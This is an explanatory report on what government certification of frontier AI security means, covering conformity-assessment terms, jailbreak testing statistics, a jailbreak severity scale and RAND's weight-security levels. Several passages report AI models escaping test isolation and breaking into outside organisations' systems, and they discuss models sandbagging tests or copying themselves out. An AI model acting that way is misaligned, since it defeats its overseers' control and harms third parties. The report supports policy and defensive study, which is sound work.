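# Government certification of frontier AI security: what a standard means and who verifies it

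## What does it mean for a government to certify an AI model as secure?

Government certification of frontier AI security is an official judgment that an advanced AI model, or the company that holds it, meets a stated set of security criteria. Governments have made similar judgments about electrical equipment and computer systems for decades. The practice is new for AI models, and its terms are not yet settled. An agency can test a model or permit its release without certifying it as secure.

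A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on guarded servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Keeping the weights on guarded servers also lets the company put safeguards between the user and the model. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help. Some are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a technique, sometimes just an oddly worded request, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

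### Four things "secure" can refer to

Calling an ordinary program secure usually means that outsiders cannot break into it. For a frontier model, "secure" can mean four different things, and an official who has checked one may know nothing about the others.

Certifying a model as secure can refer to how much harm the model could do to others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported a finding of this sort by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Two OpenAI models, acting on their own, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. A result like this measures ability, but whether a criminal with an ordinary account could get the same models to do the same thing depends on the safeguards.

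"Secure" may mean that the safeguards resist misuse. This was the issue in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, as reported in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass made the model's existing abilities available to more people. Such a weakness was not unusual. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, as finding that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks.

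A separate question is whether someone could steal the model's weights. A thief who has them can run the model on other machines without the company's classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. Safeguards on the public service don't restrict that stolen copy. To assess the risk of theft, an inspector would have to examine networks, server rooms and staff with access, which means judging the company more than the model. Each additional holder of the weights, including a government, adds a place to steal them from. President Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities and attached cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to the government's own access.

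Finally, "secure" can mean that the developer can keep the model itself under control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a failure of this kind. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a certificate for the safeguards on the public product would not have applied to the incident.

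Harmful ability differs from the other three because a developer does not fail if its model lacks it. A weak model needs little protection, so rule-writers can require extra protection or review above a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. Executive Order 14409 does this by applying the label "covered frontier model" to any model that crosses a classified threshold of cyber ability. The label means that the model is dangerous enough to review, not that anyone has found it secure.

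### From a test to a certificate

The terms for judging whether an AI model is secure come from conformity assessment, a field that developed around manufactured goods. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines it as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general. A security standard is a set of such requirements, against which someone can judge whether a model or a company is secure enough. The requirements do not have to be sensible to meet this definition, so a model could conform to all of them even if they miss the danger.

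Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. AI researchers usually call this evaluation, and it is only the first step in certification. Suppose a standard required a model to withstand 200 hours of attempts by skilled attackers without yielding a jailbreak that produces working attack code. The testers would run the attacks and report what they found. Someone would then have to review the work, including whether the attackers were skilled enough and had the same version that customers will use. A decision would follow on whether the model fulfils the requirement. If it does, the next step is what ISO/IEC call attestation, which means issuing a statement that the requirement is fulfilled. An institute that only publishes its test results has evaluated a model but not certified it.

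The certification statement has a defined scope. The issuer can repeat the checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the certified object no longer meets the requirements. The statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

The name of an attestation depends on who makes it. When a provider assesses its own product, the assessment is first-party and the attestation is called a declaration. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so hiring a security firm does not by itself make an AI company's testing independent. A certification is an attestation by a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Second parties do have a user interest. They include customers, but ISO/IEC also list government purchasing offices and regulators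 who act to protect the public.

A government agency that reviews a frontier model will often be a second party, and the vocabulary has no word for what a second party attests. Strictly speaking, then, "government certification" may be a misnomer. The workable meaning for AI is the looser one in common use, which is a formal statement by a body other than the developer that a model or company meets stated criteria. The strict distinction is still relevant because the US government reviews these models partly as a prospective user. In the order that set up the voluntary review, the White House also told officials to help federal agencies obtain covered frontier models, where appropriate, for cyber defence.

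Accreditation is official recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. In older American documents, the word can instead mean a manager's decision to let a computer system run and to accept the risk. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still lists definitions with this older meaning in its glossary, but the modern term for that decision is authorisation.

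### Certificate, authorisation, licence

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's decision to let an information system run and, in the words of NIST's glossary, "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, to individuals and to the nation. Unlike a certifier, who answers a question of fact and can get it wrong, the official chooses whether to accept that risk. An official might reasonably accept a system with known faults because the agency needs it, or reject a certified one because the agency's data are unusually sensitive.

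The US government has had trouble keeping certification separate from authorization. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, FedRAMP, assesses cloud services that federal agencies want to use, and for years it called a successful result a "FedRAMP authorization". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people took this to mean that the entire federal government had accepted the risk of using the service. The program now uses the term "FedRAMP Certification". Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) drafted for agencies, each agency must still complete its own authorization before it uses a service inside a federal system. The agency draws on the evidence in the certification package to do so.

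In a proposal for the new labels, FedRAMP warned that certification levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall" and reflect only the coverage and depth of the assessment materials. FedRAMP (2026) defines its current classes, A to D, as degrees of assurance, from minimal to significant. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, the service through which other companies' software calls its models, had passed FedRAMP's process at the Moderate level. That finding concerns the protection of a cloud service and the federal data in it, and does not address whether the model behind the service could break into a hardened network.

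A licence, unlike a certificate, is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. A legislature can make a licence depend on a certificate, but it doesn't have to, and an agency that lifts a licensing rule has certified nothing. When the Commerce Department ended the June 2026 restrictions, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those words removed a legal obstacle without attesting to the models' security. A government can also review models without requiring a licence, as in Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new ones.

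### Who writes, tests, decides and enforces

Any certification scheme needs someone to write the criteria, test against them, decide whether the results suffice, and enforce the outcome. One body can do all of this, or several can share it.

Government and private bodies share the work of certifying electrical equipment for American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for safety at work, requires approved equipment, but private standards organisations write the technical criteria and independent private laboratories do the testing. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes the process. The laboratory tests a sample or prototype. If it passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to see whether production runs will match the sample. It then issues the certificate and lets the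 manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on every unit. It returns to the factory periodically to check that the current product is identical to the one it tested. A private laboratory, rather than the manufacturer or the state, therefore both tests the product and decides whether to certify it.

OSHA handles enforcement itself. Its inspectors visit workplaces, look for the mark on equipment that needs one, and can penalise the employer if it is missing. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* states that the agency has no authority to make manufacturers certify anything. Manufacturers do so because their customers are employers, who must buy approved products. OSHA also acts as the accreditor. It decides which laboratories may certify which products, audits them regularly and makes them apply for renewal every five years. It states that recognising a laboratory does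 not mean endorsing the equipment that the laboratory certifies.

Under this scheme, changing a product after approval voids the approval. That rule is easy to follow for an electric motor, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI model because the developer may retrain it or adjust its classifiers at any time. Somebody would have to decide which changes void the approval.

Car safety in the United States separates standard-setting from testing far less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and sets the national standards itself. It also shares the crash data with the public, so outside engineers can dispute its conclusions. They can't make that check when the criteria are secret. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based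 Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors.

As of December 2026, four kinds of official action in the United States come closest to certifying an AI model: the NSA director's designation of covered frontier models, the Commerce Department's letter of 30 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, FedRAMP's certificates for cloud services built on AI models, and CAISSI's unclassified evaluations. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the Commerce Department's testing centre at NIST and was called CAISI until the autumn. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute's evaluations come closest.

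## What can a security standard measure, and what can testing prove?

The wording of a standard's requirements determines what a tester has to find out. An inspector can check directly that a company encrypts its model's weights. But a tester has to attack a model to learn whether it resists jailbreaks, and a week of failed attacks doesn't prove that a second week of attacks would fail too. Proposed requirements for frontier AI mostly take one of six forms, which fail in different ways.

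### Forms of requirement and how they fail

Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold, so reviewers must first measure how dangerous a model is. Choosing the threshold is hard. Finding a weakness helps both the person who patches it and the person who exploits it, and an ability that counts as advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A threshold that nobody updates could therefore cover models that add nothing to what attackers already have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a model has crossed one.

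A model's measured ability also differs from the risk it poses. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that researchers have spent much effort on capabilities that never became practical threats, and that an assessment should also cover attackers' working conditions and the damage that would follow. Tests can understate ability too. The Frontier Model Forum warns in a technical report on capability assessments that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that make the assessment unreliable. For example, a model able to recognise a test and underperform would score below a threshold that it exceeds.

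A list of required controls is much easier to check. In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a framework whose controls include encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insiders. An auditor can confirm all of these without attacking anything, but a company with every control in place could still have its weights stolen. In a November version, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, METR (2025) wrote that it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

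FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that tests models for their developers, launched another such list, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the standard consists entirely of defences that developers already run in production. Developers therefore can't easily claim that it is impossible to meet. But it also requires no more than current industry practice, which may be well below what a dangerous model needs.

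If a standard sets a pass mark in attack tests, the tester measures what the defences achieve, but the result depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, complains that organisations test against different sets of attacks, often without spelling them out, so their results are hard to reproduce and their claims of coverage are hard to justify to auditors and regulators. When MLCommons ran its jailbreak benchmark on 39 models, all scored worse under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings, so a pass mark based on ordinary requests would have overrated them.

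A developer could also pass any attack test by making the model refuse everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this by scoring how reliably a model refuses harmful requests together with whether it still answers harmless ones. Its index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. That test is limited because a determined attacker can look for uncommon techniques.

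A standard can instead name the attacker that the system must withstand. RAND's security levels for protecting model weights do this, and a standard for jailbreaks can do it by setting the attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports FAR.AI's estimates of what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. Other testers can repeat a test that simulates an attacker with $300, but they would struggle to imitate a foreign intelligence service, so the standards that name the strongest attackers are also the hardest to test.

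A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases suit dangers that have no agreed test, because the developer can use any relevant evidence. Anthropic's 186-page risk report is close to a safety case. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its assessment of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after recent security incidents.

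A safety case is weakest where it relies on a premise that nobody has checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Any safety argument that relied on those tests being isolated would have failed, however careful its other steps were.

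The remaining form is a severity score, which grades failures already found. A rule might allow release with known minor jailbreaks but not with a known critical one. Such a rule's effectiveness depends on how thorough the search was, because undiscovered jailbreaks get no score.

### Why a successful attack proves more than a failed one

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley set out the general problem. He defines Y as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is not in Y, but a system that nobody has broken into could still be broken into later, so no observation made today can show that it is in Y.

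One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of safeguards is sufficient. Refuting the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary would require a secure system that lacks it, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. Herley mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password was safe, nor does it refute the rule that longer passwords are necessary, because the rule's defenders can always answer that the attack is still to come.

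Lists of controls in security standards therefore tend to grow, because a new or even imagined attack is a reason to add a requirement, while a period without attacks, however long, is not a reason to remove one. There is also no good way to rank the requirements. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on which advice to ordinary users mattered most. An AI standard written as a list of controls would have the same problems, and every unnecessary control costs money or blocks legitimate users.

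Herley acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to claims that specify a time interval and the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference, because those claims can be tested. Nobody can refute "someone will jailbreak this model" unless it includes a deadline, such as "by June". The conditions also have to be definite. Herley objects to phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show convincingly that an attacker has met that description. Even with good definitions, it is hard to measure whether a defence prevents rare harms. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence works. The worst misuse of frontier models is presumably rare too, so regulators can't wait for outcome data and have to rely on tests.

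A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those that no tester tried, but it rests on assumptions about what attackers can do. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core. Researchers proved that information in it would flow only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that violated the property they had proved. This fits Herley's account of proofs, in which a successful attack reveals a wrong assumption about attackers' limits. *SoK* also quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who called the hope for mathematical certainty "idealized, and not fully realistic". Researchers haven't settled on an alternative. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity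 about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

Failed attacks are still evidence, and they count for more when the search was wide and would probably have caught a problem. For example, when Anthropic looked for incidents like the four described above, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three of the four. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second result is much better evidence than the first, although it still depends on the screening having flagged the right transcripts.

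### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers try 300 times to jailbreak a model and fail every time. Assume, for now, that every attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1%, this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 straight failures less than one time in twenty, and in this sense we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* attempts with no success, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

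Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So a model could pass the 300-attempt test and still be more likely than not to fail against such an attacker.

| Failed attempts in the test | Success rate per attempt that the test cannot rule out | Attacker's chance at that rate, 100 tries | Attacker's chance at that rate, 1,000 tries |
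|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

These are worst cases, since the true rate may be well below the bound, but a certifier who wants evidence has to use the bound. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 5,840 attempts with no successes. For that confidence level and threshold, they need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

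Measured jailbreak success rates for current models are high enough for repeated attempts to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries against the first model and 12 against the second. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim, made when Fable 5 returned to the market, that a new classifier blocks the technique behind the June restrictions "in over 99% of cases". If the remainder were close to 1% and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries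 would again be about 63%.

Real attempts, however, can depend on earlier ones. An attacker who gets a refusal learns something from it and changes the next request, so the chance of success can rise with each try. Attackers also share techniques, and once someone publishes a reliable one, the next person to use it is almost certain to succeed, whatever the average success rate was before. FAR.AI found a case of this in May 2026. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and attackers with little skill got past the new model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. A low average success rate across many other techniques does not reduce the risk from one that carries over like this.

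Testers' attempts to break a model's safeguards are rarely independent of one another, so testers may learn little more from three hundred variations on one idea than from the first few. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to refuse exactly those, and it would then pass the test with the weakness still in place. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data.

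Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defender. A company that hosts its model can notice an account that keeps sending suspicious requests and close it long before the hundredth try. Anthropic says it uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside Fable 5's classifiers. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep trying indefinitely. The real risk could therefore be far below 63% for a closely watched service and far above it for a model whose jailbreaks circulate in public.

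### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Testers who look long enough will nearly always find a jailbreak, so a rule that forbids all jailbreaks would probably forbid every frontier model. Officials need a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones. In early July 2026, shortly after a dispute with the US government over one jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The company argued that developers and governments lacked consistent terms for discussing such risks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

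Two of the scale's four criteria, capability gain and breadth, concern what the attacker gets. Capability gain is how much more the attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with existing tools. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse of the results would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to sort good answers from bad. Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

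The other two criteria concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort, and how much skill with language models, it takes to turn knowledge of the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak can therefore be simple to reproduce even if only a hacking expert could use the material it produces. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

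The scorer adds the four numbers, and the total gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak is worse in combination with other open ones.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same finding today would yield no gain, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. A CJS level, and any clearance based on one, therefore needs a date.

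Adding the scores can give two very different jailbreaks the same total. One might give experts a great deal of help on a narrow task and remain secret, while the other gives modest help on many tasks and is widely available online. A government would want to respond to these differently. A secret technique also scores lower, even though it may not stay secret. If the one person who knows it shares it, the level can rise overnight with no change in the model. Reviewers can correct for this at their discretion, but then the result depends on who the reviewers are.

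Critics have mostly compared the idea with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS works because software bugs have a stable, objectively measurable effect on a system. An AI agent, however, can produce harmful output while the system around it remains technically secure. CJS avoids part of this objection by rating what the attacker gains instead of what happens to the system. But rating "how far beyond existing tools" that gain goes requires a judgment about what hackers can already do, and two competent experts could easily disagree.

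Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a practitioner's commentary, also draws lessons from two later systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act on it. Security teams wanted both because a severity score is a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. Officials would have the same problem with a CJS level, because a jailbreak's severity alone doesn't determine whether they should restrict the model.

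A shared scale also leaves open who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* complains that AI companies listen to researchers who report jailbreaks but contest how severe the jailbreaks are, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee any action. Adam Gleave, one of its co-authors, runs FAR.AI, which makes such reports, so he has a stake as well as first-hand experience. If the developer assigns the level, the score is a first-party declaration, and a company facing a release decision has an obvious reason to prefer CJS-2 to CJS-3. The industry has still pursued a shared scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

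### What a judgment of security has to name

An official can test the claim that Fable 5 is secure only after specifying the model, its classifiers and their settings. Anthropic can adjust what it calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Two services with the same name and the same weights could therefore differ a good deal in how easy they are to break.

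A finding also has to describe the attacker in terms a tester can reproduce, such as skill, money, type of account and number of tries. It needs an end date because it can become too lenient or too strict even if the model doesn't change. Attackers learn and pass on techniques, and the tools available to everyone else change too, as Log4Shell shows.

A usable statement might then read: "A team of five specialists with ordinary accounts and $50,000 has at most a 5% chance of obtaining working attack code from this version, behind these classifiers, within four weeks. This finding lapses after six months or at any change to the classifiers." The figures are invented, but evidence could count against such a statement. One successful team would not strictly refute it, since a 5% chance sometimes comes up. If the agency hired three such teams independently and two succeeded, the statement would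 be very hard to defend, because teams with a 5% chance each would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

Testing can't determine how much risk to accept, so someone with authority has to choose the 5% figure. Lowering it involves a tradeoff. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and acknowledges that the classifiers therefore block more harmless requests, including some from people trying to secure their own systems.

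## How well must a model's weights be protected against theft?

A thief who has copied a model's weights can bypass the company's service and all its safeguards, and the company can't recall or repair the copy. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, the thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The report estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training a comparable model from scratch costs vastly more, with reported figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

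Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and few employees need to read them in full. An engineer, however, can memorize a model's architecture, and research know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, without access to the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. Protecting the weights therefore won't keep a model's abilities exclusive forever, but it can stop an attacker from getting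 the complete model at once.

### RAND's classes of attacker and security levels

RAND sorts hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on their money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. The classes describe operations rather than groups, so an intelligence service can run OC4 operations routinely and save OC5 operations for a few targets. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the class of attack with the same number.

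| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by experienced hackers | Access restrictions and logs; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers; central management of encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; approval of sensitive access by several people; a programme to detect insider threats |
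| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that shield the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data shows what the higher levels require. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, a full copy would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the same limit applies to the model's answers. At roughly four bytes per token, the whole service could send only about 250,000 tokens a second, shared among all its users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful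 and compatible with normal business and others calling them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them. The feasibility scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND warns that they may be too low because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

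Each level has a definition and a list of controls, and a company can satisfy one without the other. A system meets the definition if it can likely thwart a certain class of attack. The list is the experts' estimate of the minimum controls needed to do that. RAND calls the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An official who certified a company at SL4 would therefore have to say whether the certificate meant that the company had the listed controls or that its system could likely thwart the attacks.

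RAND doesn't prescribe a security level for any particular model. The level a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it and who would want to steal it. RAND notes that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. By the same reasoning, the required level should fall when equally capable weights become freely available.

### Turning SL5 into a specification

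In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government, released the first detailed draft of a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

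In the draft's design, the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and engineers can't experiment with code interactively. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if other defences fail, and any transfer too large for it must go on encrypted physical media. The rooms follow part of the US rules for handling sensitive intelligence. Their walls, floors and ceilings are continuous, and they have shielding against radio leakage and no wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

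A model on such a network can't answer customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are considering a company close to automating its AI research, which they expect would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. For models that do serve the public, RAND recommended developing hardware that would let outsiders use the weights without being able to extract them. Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. For instance, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attack.

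The draft builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and specifies only what SL5 adds or changes. Assessors who work with the catalogue would recognise most of the format. But nobody could certify a company against this version, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. The draft treats models that try to copy themselves out of the network as insider threats, but leaves defences specific to them for a later version.

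The draft adapts the intelligence-facility rules so that the company's chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accreditation authority. The company would therefore approve its own secure rooms, which is a first-party declaration even though the rules come from government.

### Official guidance and ways to make it binding

American agencies have published guidance on AI security, but it is voluntary and mostly addresses less demanding cases than protecting frontier weights from a foreign state. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center issued recommendations for deploying AI systems securely. NIST is writing AI supplements to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) introduced in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. NIST states that organisations are not required to use them. An outline that NIST (2026)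 released in January covers organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, and it assumes that they already meet the catalogue's moderate baseline. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that AI companies and data centre operators must either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no proven basis for assessment.

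In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second group of RAND researchers (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked for the gaps by comparing the 126 measures that the 2024 study lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing frameworks, including SP 800-53 and the NSA's guidance. Several important measures had no detailed standard, including confidential computing (the chip-level shielding in SL4), the monitoring of interactions with weights, and simulated attempts to steal them. Without a standard for monitoring, two assessors may disagree about how much is enough.

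The study was mainly about how to get companies to adopt such measures. Its researchers examined US security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records and other sensitive assets. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI companies at the time. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement, and that weakness in any of these tends to leave gaps in security. For example, some electricity companies didn't fully follow the industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress provided for penalties. The office that enforces the security of American health records lost 30% of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

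Mitch and colleagues set out several options for AI without picking a winner:

- Congress could impose mandatory standards on developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government hacking tests and fines.
- The government could require authorisation only from developers whose models federal agencies use.
- An industry consortium could certify companies that choose to join.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help on specific problems.

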